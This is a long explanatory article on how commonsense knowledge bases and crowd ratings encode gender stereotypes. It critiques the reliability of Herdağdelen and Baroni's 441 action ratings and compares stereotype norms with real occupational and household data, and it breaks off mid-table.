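# Gender stereotypes in commonsense knowledge bases and in crowd ratings of everyday actions

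## What is a commonsense knowledge base, and how can it carry expectations about gender?

Most people associate becoming a nurse with women and catching a football with men. Picking berries is also associated with women, but much less strongly. All three actions appear, as "become nurse", "catch football" and "pick berry", in Open Mind Common Sense (OMCS), a commonsense knowledge base. Such a knowledge base is a collection of everyday facts for computers to use, and volunteers wrote the ones in OMCS. None of the three phrases mentions a woman or a man. Readers add the gender, and software can too, since programs that answer questions, write stories or hold conversations have used these collections for background knowledge.

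Herdağdelen and Baroni (2011), in *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text*, describe commonsense knowledge as simple facts that nearly everyone knows but people rarely state, such as that mountains are taller than buildings and rivers flow downhill. People leave these facts out because they assume everyone else already knows them. This makes common sense hard to collect from text, since even a program that reads millions of pages will rarely find a statement that rivers flow downhill. Researchers call this mismatch between the world and what people write about it reporting bias. *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?* (2022) treats it as a central difficulty for systems that extract facts from text, and reports better results after giving a language model a little extra training on children's texts, whose writers presumably take less for granted.

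OMCS avoided the problem by asking people directly. The MIT Media Lab began the project in 1999, and more than 16,000 people contributed more than 700,000 facts in English through a web page. The project stores each fact as a triple of two concepts and the relation that joins them. For example, (apple, AtLocation, apple tree) means that apples are found on apple trees. Herdağdelen and Baroni counted 49,754 of the 267,364 distinct concepts in OMCS as actions, which they defined as multi-word phrases that begin with a verb. The collection is untidy, as one would expect of volunteer work, and includes triples such as (preserve, AtLocation, do what).

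### The main resources after OMCS

ConceptNet grew out of OMCS. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes it as a graph whose nodes are words and phrases and whose links are labeled relations, so "a dog has a tail" becomes (dog, HasA, tail). Version 5.5 has 36 core relations, over 8 million nodes and over 21 million links. But 18.1 million of those links come from Wiktionary, the volunteer-written dictionary, and mostly widen the vocabulary across languages. Much of the commonsense knowledge in ConceptNet, such as the fact that people use cars for driving, comes from OMCS and from online games that researchers designed to collect everyday knowledge.

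Bhakthavatsalam, Anastasiades and Clark (2020) built GenericsKB from existing text, starting with about 1.7 billion sentences, nearly all from a 2001 crawl of .edu websites. After cleaning the text, they applied 27 hand-written rules to keep general statements about a kind of thing ("Trees remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere") and remove sentences that only make sense in context. This left about 3.4 million sentences. Crowd workers judged 10,000 of these, and the team trained a classifier on the judgments to score every sentence for whether it expresses a useful general truth. Two annotators checked 100 sentences from the best-scoring part and accepted 85% on average.

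Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) went back to asking people when they built *ATOMIC*, and gave reporting bias as their reason. ATOMIC holds 877,000 if-then facts about events. The researchers took about 24,000 event phrases from stories, books and other text and replaced each mention of a person with a placeholder such as "PersonX". They paid crowd workers to write what typically happens before and after each event, how the people involved feel, and how others would describe PersonX. For "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee", the answers include that PersonX needs to put the coffee in the filter, that PersonY will be grateful, and that PersonX is helpful and deferential.

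COMeT is a language model that generates new facts of the same kind. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, took an early GPT model, which had already learned from a large body of ordinary text, and trained it further on triples from ATOMIC or ConceptNet. The model receives the first concept and the relation of a triple, say "take a nap" and Causes, and learns to produce the rest, "have energy". It can then complete triples about events that no contributor wrote about. Human judges accepted 91.7% of its top answers in the ConceptNet format and 77.5% in the ATOMIC format, compared with about 86% of ATOMIC facts that people had written. The earlier training on ordinary text raised the model's average score from human judges on ATOMIC by 14% in relative terms. A gendered association in COMeT's output could therefore come from either the knowledge base or that ordinary text.

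### What they are for now

Large language models now supply much of this knowledge without relying on a list of facts. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) report on a workshop of more than 50 researchers. They accept that this approach works for many applications, but object that the models' knowledge is implicit and comes without formal guarantees. They want a curated body of knowledge that people can examine and verify, with a record of where each item came from and the context in which it holds. They don't think ConceptNet is that resource, because its triples are not expressive enough for much general knowledge.

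Researchers have since found other uses for the older resources. Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2026), in *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, used ConceptNet to look up how the words of two sentences relate (a dog is an animal, a dog is distinct from a cat) and gave those relations to language models that had to judge whether one sentence implied the other. Accuracy rose, by more than 10% for some models. Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, borrowed the format of ATOMIC, which they consider largely Western-centric. They had GPT-4o write if-then facts about daily life in five countries, 37,363 in English and 16,709 in the countries' own languages, and found that the resulting collection improved smaller models' reasoning about culture. *Commonsense Generation and Evaluation for Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models* (2025) also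 keeps ATOMIC's relation types but has a model write the facts. In *Commonsense on Demand* (2025), the models write whatever background facts a pair of sentences seems to need, without using a stored resource.

The expectations about gender in OMCS came from about 16,000 volunteers, whereas those in a resource written by a language model come from the text the model learned from, which was written by people nobody could fully list.

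### How gender gets in

A commonsense knowledge base carries expectations about gender most plainly in statements that explicitly mention women or men. Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) audited ConceptNet and GenericsKB for prejudice and favoritism in *Lawyers are Dishonest?* and found a ConceptNet triple to the effect that grandmothers are capable of forwarding numerous annoying prayer emails. Another triple uses the relation UsedFor, which links cars to driving, to link "lady" to an obscenity. The contributors may have been joking, but these triples have the same form as (dog, HasA, tail), so a program reading the network can't tell by form which are jokes and which are facts. Such statements are harder to get into GenericsKB because one of its 27 rules rejects any sentence with a personal pronoun such as "he" or "she". That rule excludes "She became a nurse", but a general statement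 about women or grandmothers could still get in.

A search for words like "lady" will find facts of that sort but miss "become nurse", which contains no gendered word. Herdağdelen and Baroni had crowd workers rate actions from OMCS on a scale from -2 (typically feminine) to 2 (typically masculine), and "become nurse" averaged -2.00, "catch football" 2.00 and "pick berry" -0.60. All three phrases would remain in the knowledge base even if every gendered noun were deleted.

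Words for character may work in a similar way. In ATOMIC, someone who makes another person's coffee is "helpful" and someone who pays a compliment is "caring". *Are the Processes Underlying Discrimination the Same for Women and Men?*, a review of research on gender bias at work, gives those two words as examples of communality, the concern for others that stereotypes attribute to women. A reader or a model could therefore associate these entries with women even if no ATOMIC worker had a woman in mind. The entries alone can't show whether either does.

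Gaps in a knowledge base can also affect how it represents gender. Mehrabi and colleagues counted the facts about each gender and occupation word on their list and found totals ranging from zero to several thousand. A system that relies on the resource will have little information about a group with few entries, and that information will depend heavily on what a handful of people chose to write.

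Language models can also take an unnamed person to be a man. In "A person prepared a meal", the cook could be anyone. *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2021) describes a model that leans toward accepting a follow-up sentence in which the person is male, but answers "not necessarily" when the person is female. The correct answer is "not necessarily" both times. Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez use nearly the same case to explain the logic: every man is a person, but a person could be a woman. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) found that a model similarly defaulted to "he" until a sentence gave it enough evidence of a woman. "He" was nearly four times as frequent as "she" in the paper's setup. *DAIQ* (2025) found that newer models still show the pattern. When they had to guess the gender of an anonymous questioner, they showed a weak male default on professional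 topics such as finance and software, and tended to guess a woman when the question concerned care or wellness.

ATOMIC's "PersonX" is open to the same reading. The placeholder keeps gender out of the stored text, and Sap and colleagues call X "she" in their example of someone repelling an attack. But a model that treats PersonX as a man will associate whatever it learns about PersonX with men. *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference* (2021) removes gender from stories, gives COMeT sentences such as "Protagonist made spaghetti for CharacterA", and collects the motives and traits the model infers. The paper acknowledges a similar risk, that COMeT might introduce some gender bias of its own even though its input contains none.

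### Four things an expectation can be

"People expect nurses to be women" can mean several things, and what a knowledge base should do with it depends largely on which is meant. It may mean that people believe women typically become nurses, that they think nursing is right for women or wrong for men, or that they know about the association, whether or not they share it. The speaker may also mean the proportion of nurses who are women, a statistic that can be checked.

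Social psychologists already make most of these distinctions. *Comparing Prescriptive and Descriptive Gender Stereotypes About Children, Adults, and the Elderly* separates descriptive beliefs, about what women and men typically do, from prescriptive ones, about what they should do. Prescriptive beliefs can encourage behavior or forbid it. People want women to be warm and cooperative and disapprove when they are intimidating or arrogant; they want men to be assertive and independent and disapprove when they are weak. *Linda's Cars versus Dominik's Dolls* calls the forbidding kind "proscriptive" and treats prescriptive stereotypes as a subset of descriptive ones, so a single belief can be both. "Boys don't play with dolls" can be an observation or a warning, and the wording doesn't show which.

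Studies that measure knowledge of a stereotype separately from belief in it also find that the two differ. *The cost of social influence*, a study of how gender affects whom people copy, gave participants one score for knowledge of gender stereotypes and another for endorsement. Knowledge scores were far higher (partial eta squared 0.68, a very large effect by the usual standards). *Endorsement of gender stereotypes in gender diverse and cisgender adolescents* asked adolescents for their own views and, separately, for their predictions of what their parents thought. The adolescents' and parents' own views averaged 3.07 on a five-point scale where 3 is neutral, only slightly toward the stereotypical side.

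The wording of a question can change which kind of expectation it measures. *Dealing with a Crisis* asked participants how much they agreed that "people expect me to" do things such as "make important decisions", a prescription for men, and "be sensitive to the fate of other people", a prescription for women. A woman could strongly agree that people expect her to be sensitive even if she resents it.

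*Are the Processes Underlying Discrimination the Same for Women and Men?* defines gender stereotypes as shared beliefs that affect how people judge women and men, whether or not the beliefs are accurate. It traces them to women doing more than their share of caregiving and domestic work and men holding more than their share of powerful jobs. On this account, a stereotype can start from a real imbalance and still exaggerate it, or persist after the imbalance has gone.

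Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, object to the assumption that human common sense is uniform, because people differ in what they count as common sense. An entry in OMCS is good evidence that one volunteer thought something was obvious, but weaker evidence that everybody does.

None of ConceptNet's 36 core relations shows whether people believe a statement, approve of it or merely know that others believe it, so a triple linking women to nursing would look the same in all three cases. Herdağdelen and Baroni thought this was a problem for systems that have to deal with people. They thought such a system should know that people expect women to like shopping and men to like football, whether or not those expectations are right. But unless someone makes these beliefs explicit, they may sit "hidden and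 intermixed" with the objective facts. To make them explicit, someone first had to find out which actions people regard as masculine or feminine.

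## How did crowd annotators rate 441 everyday actions?

Herdağdelen and Baroni collected ratings from 112 people through Crowdflower, a company that distributed small online tasks to large numbers of workers. The rating score of a phrase such as "become nurse" is the average of the answers it received. The researchers wanted to use these scores to evaluate estimates of an action's gender that they planned to compute from text, and this purpose affected which phrases people rated.

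### Choosing the phrases

The researchers found the 49,754 actions in OMCS by selecting phrases that began with a verb. They counted a word as a verb if it appeared much more often as a verb than as anything else in a two-billion-word collection of British web pages. This loose rule also let in phrases that hardly describe actions, such as "feel cold" and "do what".

Herdağdelen and Baroni planned to use text from Twitter (now X), so they excluded most of these phrases and kept only the 21,442 actions that occurred in their collection of English tweets. They then drew 702 of those at random.

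The random draw is one of the study's strengths. A list written to study stereotypes would probably contain mostly obvious examples, such as nursing and football, whereas a random sample gives some idea of how people see ordinary actions. But the sample can only represent actions that people tweeted about between November 2009 and the start of February 2010. The time of year may partly explain why it includes "build snowman".

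The phrases also lack articles and sometimes other small words, as in "try solve problem". The meaning is usually still clear, but "put weight" could mean gaining weight or loading a barbell, and a rater might well rate those two actions differently.

### Collecting and filtering the ratings

Raters could answer "typically feminine" (-2), "slightly feminine" (-1), "neutral" (0), "slightly masculine" (1) or "typically masculine" (2). A sixth option was for phrases that were meaningless or weren't verb phrases.

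The researchers first removed 97 phrases that had fewer than five raters, which left 605. They then removed another 164 (27%) because the majority answer was "meaningless", which left the 441 in the dataset. That is a high rejection rate for a collection of common sense, although some sensible phrases may have looked like nonsense because small words were missing.

Every rater judged at least 18 phrases, but no one came close to rating the whole list. The average rater must have judged at least 27, since 605 phrases with five or more raters each received at least 3,025 answers in total. Each phrase had its own small group of raters, so two phrases' scores can differ partly because different people rated them.

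The panels also varied in size. "Generate revenue" has a score of 0.71, an average that requires at least seven whole-number answers. Other scores could be based on fewer than five numerical ratings, because a phrase stayed in the dataset if only a minority of its raters called it meaningless, and Herdağdelen and Baroni do not explain how they treated those answers when they calculated the mean.

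### Where the gender came from

Herdağdelen and Baroni took the list of actions from OMCS and the gender ratings from crowd annotators. They used only the concepts in OMCS's triples and ignored the relations, which are the parts that assert something. A score of -2.00 for "become nurse" therefore reflects how a few raters saw those two words, not whether any OMCS volunteer linked nursing to women. The study as a whole does not show that OMCS asserts the stereotypes its raters expressed.

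ConceptNet's entry for "get education" shows what contributors to OMCS typically recorded about an action. According to the entry, earning a living, fixing a computer and writing a program all require getting an education, a school is used for it, and "a person" wants it. Nothing in the entry indicates a woman or a man, so someone who rated "get education" as masculine or feminine would be adding information that the entry doesn't contain.

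Some OMCS phrases do mention gender. Another ConceptNet entry, also from OMCS volunteers, lists "buy her a ring" as a prerequisite of "propose to a woman". The entry doesn't specify who is proposing, but most readers will picture a man.

### The scores

Herdağdelen and Baroni printed a small sample of the ratings, which they chose to cover the whole range. Most of it appears here:

| Action | Rating score |
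|---|---|
| become nurse | -2.00 |
| make doll | -2.00 |
| freshen up | -1.60 |
| get assistance | -1.33 |
| feel cold | -1.20 |
| pick berry | -0.60 |
| put weight | -0.40 |
| resolve problem | 0.00 |
| ask stupid question | 0.20 |
| join circus | 0.33 |
| generate revenue | 0.71 |
| impress people | 1.00 |
| try solve problem | 1.00 |
| see pretty girl | 1.60 |
| catch football | 2.00 |
| want woman | 2.00 |

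Much of this is familiar, with nursing, dolls and looking presentable at the feminine end and sport, money and making an impression at the masculine end. A score of 2.00 or -2.00 is possible only if all the counted ratings were the same, so everyone whose answer counted rated becoming a nurse "typically feminine".

"Want woman" and "see pretty girl" each have a woman or girl as the object without specifying the subject, and the raters evidently pictured a man. The score of 2.00 for "want woman" depends on the assumption that people who desire women are men, which leaves out women who are attracted to women. The score of 1.60 for "see pretty girl" is odder, because women see pretty girls as often as men do. It makes sense mainly if raters took "see" to include sexual or romantic interest. Both scores are about who desires whom, so a program that treated them as evidence about everyday activities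 like "catch football" would misinterpret them.

The scores for solving problems are harder to explain. "Try solve problem" scored 1.00, clearly masculine, while "resolve problem" scored exactly 0.00. "Resolve issue", which appears later in the paper but not in the printed sample, was slightly feminine. The raters may have been picking up a real difference in connotation, if "resolve issue" suggests a quarrel between friends and "solve problem" suggests engineering. Or the scores may differ by chance, because three small panels produced them. With five raters, one person who switches from "neutral" to "typically masculine" moves the score by 0.4.

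### How many actions have a gender?

Of the 441 actions, 380 (86%) have a score other than zero. A single answer can move a score away from zero, so this doesn't show that people see 86% of everyday actions as masculine or feminine. For example, "ask stupid question" has a score of 0.20, which it would get if four people called it neutral and one called it slightly masculine.

Raters answering at random would have produced about as many non-zero scores. If five people each picked a point on the five-point scale at random, their answers would average exactly zero in 381 of the 3,125 possible combinations, or about 12% of the time. That would give about 54 zeros among 441 phrases, and the dataset has 61.

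The extreme scores are much better evidence that raters were responding to the phrases. Only two of the 3,125 possible combinations of five answers put all five at the same end of the scale, so random answers should produce fewer than one such phrase in a dataset of this size, yet the printed sample alone contains four. Random answers also wouldn't tend to put dolls at one end and football at the other.

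### Did the raters agree?

Herdağdelen and Baroni report one measure of agreement, which is how often a rater's answer to a phrase matched the majority answer among the phrase's other raters. The average was 44.29%. They compare this with the 16.67% expected if people chose at random among the six options.

The 44.29% agreement is more than two and a half times the chance rate of 16.67%, but that rate is the right baseline only if all six answers are equally popular. Suppose five people rate a list of phrases without reading them. Each chooses "neutral" 60% of the time out of habit and divides the other 40% evenly among the remaining five options. The majority answer will usually be "neutral", and each person will match the majority about 50% of the time. Their agreement would be higher than the study's, even though their ratings contain no information about the phrases.

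James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measuring agreement between annotators, warns that raw agreement can overstate reliability for this reason. The usual remedy is to subtract the agreement one would expect by chance and divide by the most that anyone could have achieved beyond it:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A result of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The methods differ in how they estimate chance. An early one from 1954, the S coefficient, assumes that all categories are equally likely, as the 16.67% baseline does. Cohen's kappa, which is much more common, uses how often the annotators actually chose each category. The choice matters a great deal here. With chance at 16.67%, the study's agreement comes out at 0.33. With chance at 50%, as in the invented example, it comes out at -0.11,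 slightly worse than chance. (Neither number is a true S or kappa, since those compare annotators with each other and the study compared each rater with a majority.)

The real baseline probably lies between the two. Herdağdelen and Baroni don't report how often raters chose each answer, but "meaningless" was the majority answer for 27% of the 605 phrases, compared with about 17% if all six options had been equally popular. So raters chose some options somewhat more often than others.

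Another reason not to rely on the 44.29% figure is that it covers all 605 phrases, including the 164 that the researchers later discarded. If raters agreed that "do what" was meaningless, that would have counted as agreement, although it has nothing to do with gender. If raters matched the majority 60% of the time on the discarded phrases, for example, the figure for the remaining 441 would be only about 38%. If they agreed less often on the discarded phrases than on the rest, it would be above 44.29%.

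The measure is also too strict because it treats "slightly feminine" and "typically feminine" as just as much of a disagreement as "typically feminine" and "typically masculine". A panel could agree unanimously that an action is feminine and still get a poor agreement score because its members differed over how feminine. James recommends weighted kappa for scales like this one because it gives partial credit for ratings that are close. Krippendorff's alpha would suit the study even better because it can take account of distance on the scale and also works when each rater saw only part of the list.

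Agreement between individuals also doesn't establish how reliable the dataset's average ratings are, because averaging cancels out some of the raters' individual quirks. The intraclass correlation, another measure that James describes, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items. If such differences accounted for 30% of the variation in single answers, they would account for about 68% of the variation in averages of five. Herdağdelen and Baroni didn't report a figure of this kind, so it is unknown whether the 2011 ratings do better or worse than that.

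This was not unusual. James cites a 2024 analysis of 591 language datasets that found inconsistent quality control and called for more standardized reporting. Still, it means that the plausibility of the extreme scores is a stronger reason to trust the ratings than the published agreement figure, and that plausibility doesn't show that the middle scores are reliable.

### What an average of zero can hide

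The paper gives only mean ratings, so actions with the same score may differ in how much annotators agreed. If five people all rate an action as neutral, its score is 0. If five people rate another action -2, -1, 0, 1 and 2, its score is also 0, although two of them think it's feminine and two think it's masculine. The standard deviation, which measures how far ratings spread around their mean, would distinguish the two cases because it is 0 in the first and about 1.4 in the second.

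Psychologists have found this problem in other word ratings. Pollock (2017), in *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables*, examined a database in which about 25 people rated each of 40,000 English words from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete). If half of them rate a word 1 and the other half rate it 5, the average is 3, and researchers may take the word to be moderately concrete even though no rater thought so.

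Of the nouns in the database with averages near 3, only a handful had a standard deviation even slightly below 1. Pollock concluded that the middle of the scale consisted mostly of words people disagreed about. Some of the disagreement may come from words with two meanings, such as "deed", which can be a legal document or a heroic act. *Beyond concreteness*, a 2025 article on word meaning, repeats the warning and adds "game" and "side" as examples of words with both concrete and abstract senses.

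Some phrases in the gender ratings are also ambiguous. Raters found "come out" slightly masculine, but the phrase can mean leaving a building or telling people that one is gay, and the score doesn't show which meaning they had in mind.

The problem may be less severe for gender than for concreteness. Pollock points out that it's hard to say what a half-concrete word would be, so people have little reason to choose the middle of that scale. "Neutral" is easier to understand, and it seems to fit many actions. Most of the 61 zeros probably don't hide strong disagreement about whether an action was for women or men. But some might, and a program that treated every zero as ungendered would get those wrong.

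Scores near the middle have the same weakness. The -0.60 for "pick berry" could reflect a mild association that most people share, with three raters answering "slightly feminine" and two "neutral". It could also reflect an association that is strong for some people and absent for others, with two raters answering "typically feminine", two "neutral" and one "slightly masculine". Pollock advises researchers to choose words with the lowest possible standard deviations across raters, and the same advice would suit anyone using these actions in an experiment.

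### The published dataset

Herdağdelen and Baroni released two datasets with their paper in the *Journal of the American Society for Information Science and Technology*. One contains the 441 actions and their human ratings. The other contains all 21,442 actions they found on Twitter, with scores they computed from tweets and web pages.

Herdağdelen's profile on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, lists the repository "Gender-Expectations" for the ratings and "Gender-Expectations-Predictions" for the computed scores. The profile describes the second as covering all the actions in ConceptNet, but the scores cover 21,442 actions, less than half of the 49,754 that the researchers counted in OMCS alone.

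People rated only about 2% of the actions in the larger set. The scores for the other 98% are estimates from text, which the study did not check against human opinion.

### What is missing from the record

Herdağdelen and Baroni did not record the raters' gender. If women and men see some actions differently, a panel of five women might have scored an action differently from a panel of five men, and there is no way to check. The whole dataset could also be skewed if most of the 112 raters were of one gender.

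The raters' locations aren't reported either, which could matter a lot for "catch football." Catching the ball is central to American football, but in most of the world "football" means soccer, where only the goalkeeper may catch it. Raters in both places might call the action masculine, but they would be rating different things. Expectations about berry picking or nursing could also vary between countries.

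The paper doesn't describe any check for careless raters, such as mixing in questions with obvious answers. With panels this small, one inattentive person could noticeably change the score of every phrase they judged.

The biggest uncertainty is how raters understood the question. According to Herdağdelen and Baroni, each rater gave "his/her opinion about the phrase", which suggests a personal view, yet the researchers treat the results as the stereotypical expectations of people in general. A rater who thinks nursing is equally suitable for everyone could honestly answer "neutral" as a personal opinion, or "typically feminine" as a report of what most people expect. Because of the word "typically", some raters might also have considered how many nurses are in fact women. Answers based on all of these readings went into the same average.

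## What do such ratings measure, and how well do they match what women and men do?

Herdağdelen and Baroni let their raters decide what "typically feminine" meant. Psychologists who study reading have to be more careful, because their experiments depend on knowing what readers expect. They have tried different questions, balanced their panels of raters and, in some cases, compared the ratings with official statistics.

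### Associations and proportions

A researcher can ask raters how masculine or feminine an activity is, or what percentage of the people who do it are women. Answers to the two questions will often agree, but only the second question has a correct answer.

*The Glasgow Norms*, a set of ratings for 5,500 English words, records how strongly people associate each word with male or female behavior. An earlier experiment that it describes used "frog", "cigar" and "guitar" as masculine words and "duck", "flute" and "heaven" as feminine ones. Frogs are presumably female about as often as ducks are, so those two ratings can't come from knowledge of proportions. A person can also think of the flute as feminine while knowing that plenty of men play it.

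For names of jobs and other roles, many researchers prefer to ask about the proportions of women and men. *What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?* (Gygax, Garnham and Doehren, 2016) reprints the instructions from a large project that did this for 422 English role names. Participants chose a point on an 11-point scale from "0% women/100% men" to "100% women/0% men". The researchers asked them for the real proportion as they saw it, not for their views on gender equality.

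That rules out one misreading, but the instructions still mix proportions with associations. Participants are asked to choose "100% women" if they "associate" a group exclusively with women, and to answer quickly without thinking much about what each group means. Those who do so may well report the first picture that comes to mind.

Herdağdelen and Baroni's scale mixes the two as well, because "feminine" suggests an association and "typically" a frequency.

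### Asking about women or asking about men

A researcher who asks for a percentage still has to choose whether to ask about women or about men. In principle the choice makes no difference, because anyone who thinks 70% of the people who do something are women should also think 30% are men. In *Elicitation Bias Caused by Minority/Majority Focus in Norming Studies of Gender Ratios*, Rosar and Zacharski (2026) tested whether people's answers are that consistent.

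The study covered 96 activities, such as taking the train, and 306 German speakers took part. One group estimated the percentage of women among the people who do each activity, and the other estimated the percentage of men. Rosar and Zacharski subtracted the second group's estimates from 100 to get percentages of women, then compared the two groups' averages.

The two sets correlated at 0.92, so both groups put the activities in nearly the same order. Yet 67 of the 96 activities differed significantly between the two versions. These results are compatible because a constant gap between the groups does not affect the correlation. If one group's figures were all ten points higher than the other's, the correlation would be 1.

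For strongly stereotyped activities, people gave more stereotyped estimates when the question asked about the gender they see as the minority. Playing the harp, for example, is stereotyped as female. People who estimated the percentage of harpists who are men implied a larger share of women than people who estimated the percentage of women directly. With invented numbers, the first group might say that 15% of harpists are men, which implies 85% women, while the second group says that 75% are women. For smoking a pipe, a male stereotype, the question about women produced the more stereotyped estimates.

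Rosar and Zacharski suggest a different motive for each version. People asked to estimate the majority may choose a moderate number because they don't want to seem prejudiced. People asked to estimate the minority may choose a low number because they believe the group is underrepresented and want their answer to fit that belief. The study measured only estimates, so these are just possible explanations.

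For the neutral activities, the estimates for women and for men added up to more than 100%, so people don't always give too low a figure for whichever gender the question names. That simpler explanation would account for both the harp and the pipe, but not for these activities.

The wording affects most activities, but some of the 29 effects may be too small to matter to anyone who only wants to sort activities into feminine, neutral and masculine. With about 150 people in each group, even a fairly small gap is statistically significant. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, for example, a gap of about 3.4 points would be significant.

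### Who rates, and which way the scale runs

The raters' own gender and the direction of the scale can also influence the results. Two sets of Dutch ratings include precautions against both.

To find activities for the reading experiment in *The processing of the Dutch masculine generic zijn 'his' across stereotype contexts*, Redl, Eerland and Sanders (2018) asked 40 people, 20 of them men, how likely a man or a woman was to do each of 123 activities. The seven-point scale had "female" on the left for half of the raters and "male" on the left for the other half. After the researchers converted all answers to one scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), the averages ranged from 1.2 for adjusting a bra to 6.5 for shaving a moustache.

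Three years later, Redl, Frank and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise with 363 activities in *The male bias of a generically-intended masculine pronoun*. All 56 raters judged the whole list in random order, with 14 women and 14 men using each direction of the scale. The researchers stressed that the ratings should reflect how people saw reality, not their ideal world. Planning a girls' night out had the lowest rating, 1.2, and planning a guys' night out had the highest, 6.8.

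Redl and her coauthors took these precautions because earlier studies had found that rater gender and scale direction affect ratings. They didn't report separate averages for women and men, so their data don't show how much rater gender affected the ratings. Even with a balanced panel, a neutral average can hide a disagreement between women and men. The 2021 team published the standard deviation of each activity's ratings and used only activities with a standard deviation below 1 in the experiment.

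Jankowiak, Naranowicz and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotypically thinking*, collected ratings from 317 people for 240 nouns in Polish and 240 in English, and found that women's ratings showed stronger stereotypes than men's. They interpret this as a sign that women have internalized the stereotypes more. The women may instead have known the stereotypes better, or been more willing to report them, without agreeing with them any more than the men did.

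The largest of these collections covers single words. For *Semantic gender*, Vankrunkelsven, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 80 people rate 24,037 Dutch words, with ten women and ten men rating each word. The five-point scale closely resembles Herdağdelen and Baroni's. NoRaRe's *Dataset Vankrunkelsven 2024 SemanticGender* lists its labels, which run from "very feminine" through "neutral" to "very masculine". The average ratings were highly reliable and correlated well with similar ratings of English words.

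That is encouraging for this type of scale, but averages of twenty raters are much more reliable than averages of five. If real differences between items accounted for 68% of the variation in averages of five answers, they would account for about 90% in averages of twenty.

Redl, Eerland and Sanders also found that such ratings can predict how other people read. In their main experiment, 82 people who had not been raters read pairs of sentences while a camera tracked their eyes. One pair began with everyone doing yoga exercises, which the raters had judged female, and continued with either a woman's name or a man's. Readers spent longer on the name and on rereading earlier words when the name was a man's (an average of 405 milliseconds, compared with 362 for a woman's). Other Dutch speakers evidently shared the raters' expectation and used it while reading. But a woman's name caused no significant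 delay after a male activity such as practicing soccer tricks, although the male activities were rated about as strongly as the female ones. The researchers connect this with findings that people disapprove more of men who break with gender expectations than of women who do. If that explains the difference, an activity's rating alone would not be enough to predict how much an exception will surprise people.

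### How accurate are estimates for occupations?

Garnham, Doehren and Gygax (2015), in *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms*, set out to check 281 people's estimates for the 422 English role names. They searched UK employment statistics first, then other government sources, academic work and reputable websites, and found real figures for 290 roles.

Across those 290 roles, the estimates correlated with the real proportions at 0.755. The average estimate was 43% women, and the real average was 44%.

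Part of the remaining mismatch arose because official job categories often didn't correspond to the words people had judged. Zoologists, for example, belonged to a broader category of biological scientists and biochemists, and "manager" appeared in 1,336 job descriptions. When the researchers set aside 85 doubtful cases, the correlation for the remaining 205 roles rose to 0.849. The correlation for the doubtful cases was 0.273.

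The estimates for seven roles were wrong by more than 50 percentage points: tailor, barber, probation officer, hunter, archivist, curator and butler. All seven overestimated the share of men. Only barber had a real figure that the researchers trusted, so the pattern may not mean that male stereotypes are stronger than female ones. The official statistics left out the number of women or men in a job when there were too few for a reliable estimate, and the researchers' calculation treated the missing number as zero. For shoemakers, the statistics listed 6,305 men and no figure for women, but there could have been as many as 4,713 women, or 43% of the trade.

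Participants also avoided extreme estimates. The real proportion of women ranged from 0% to 100%, while the average estimates ranged only from 15% to 84%. Garnham and colleagues suggest that participants may have known that a job had a few women in it and so rejected "0% women", even though the next option, 10%, was too high. They also suggest that participants may have wanted to look open-minded.

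The same three researchers returned to the data in 2016 and fitted a straight line to the 205 reliable cases:

estimated proportion of women = 0.242 + 0.479 × real proportion of women

People generally knew which jobs had more women, but they underestimated how uneven the split was. The line gives an estimate of 48% for a job that is 50% female, 67% for one that is 90% female, and 29% for one that is 10% female.

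The coarse scale can't be the whole explanation. For a job with no women, the line gives an estimate of 24%, although participants could have chosen 0% or 10%. The official statistics were partly responsible, since the slope rose from 0.479 to 0.564 when Gygax and colleagues left out the roles with an official figure of exactly 0% or 100%. Averaging may also contribute. If most people correctly say that 5% of the workers in some trade are women, but a few have no idea and say 50%, the average will be too high.

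Gustafsson Sendén, Klysing and colleagues (2019), in *The (Not So) Changing Man*, found the same tendency in Sweden. Participants judged every strongly segregated occupation in the study to be more gender-balanced than it was. The researchers attribute this to Swedes' image of their country as equal, which may have led people to overestimate how many women had become mechanics and how many men had become nurses.

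The British results suggest that a special Swedish explanation may be unnecessary. The table compares the Swedish estimates with what the British line would predict for occupations with the same real proportions. (The Swedish participants' average figures for women and men added up to only 85% to 92%, so the table rescales them to 100%.)

| Occupation | Real share of women in Sweden | Swedish estimate | Prediction from the British line |
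|---|---|---|---|
| Car mechanic | 3% | 23% | 26% |
| Pilot | 7% | 28% | 28% |
| Civil engineer | 16% | 41% | 32% |
| Stockbroker | 24% | 34% | 36% |
| Receptionist | 80% | 71% | 63% |
| Hairdresser | 88% | 64% | 66% |
| Nurse | 90% | 67% | 67% |
| Preschool teacher | 96% | 71% | 70% |

The Swedish estimates are within about three points of the prediction, except those for civil engineers and receptionists. People in both countries seem to underestimate real differences by a similar amount, regardless of how equal they believe their country is.

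### Housework and other everyday tasks

Most of what people do in a day isn't an occupation, so employment statistics don't cover it. Time-use surveys record everyday activities by asking people what they did during the day and how long it took.

Gustafsson Sendén and colleagues also asked people to estimate how much of various household tasks the woman does in a present-day Swedish family with a mother and a father. They had no official figures to compare the estimates with. The best available comparison is with American data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities and percent of the civilian population* gives the percentages of men and women aged 15 and over who did each activity on an average day in 2025. Women make up about 51% of the population that the survey covers, so their share of the people doing each activity can be calculated from those percentages.

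| Task | Swedish estimate of the woman's share | Women's share of Americans doing it on an average day |
|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 66% | 75% |
| Cleaning | 66% | 68% |
| Playing with children | 59% | 57% |
| Cooking | 58% | 56% |
| Helping children with homework | 58% | 71% |
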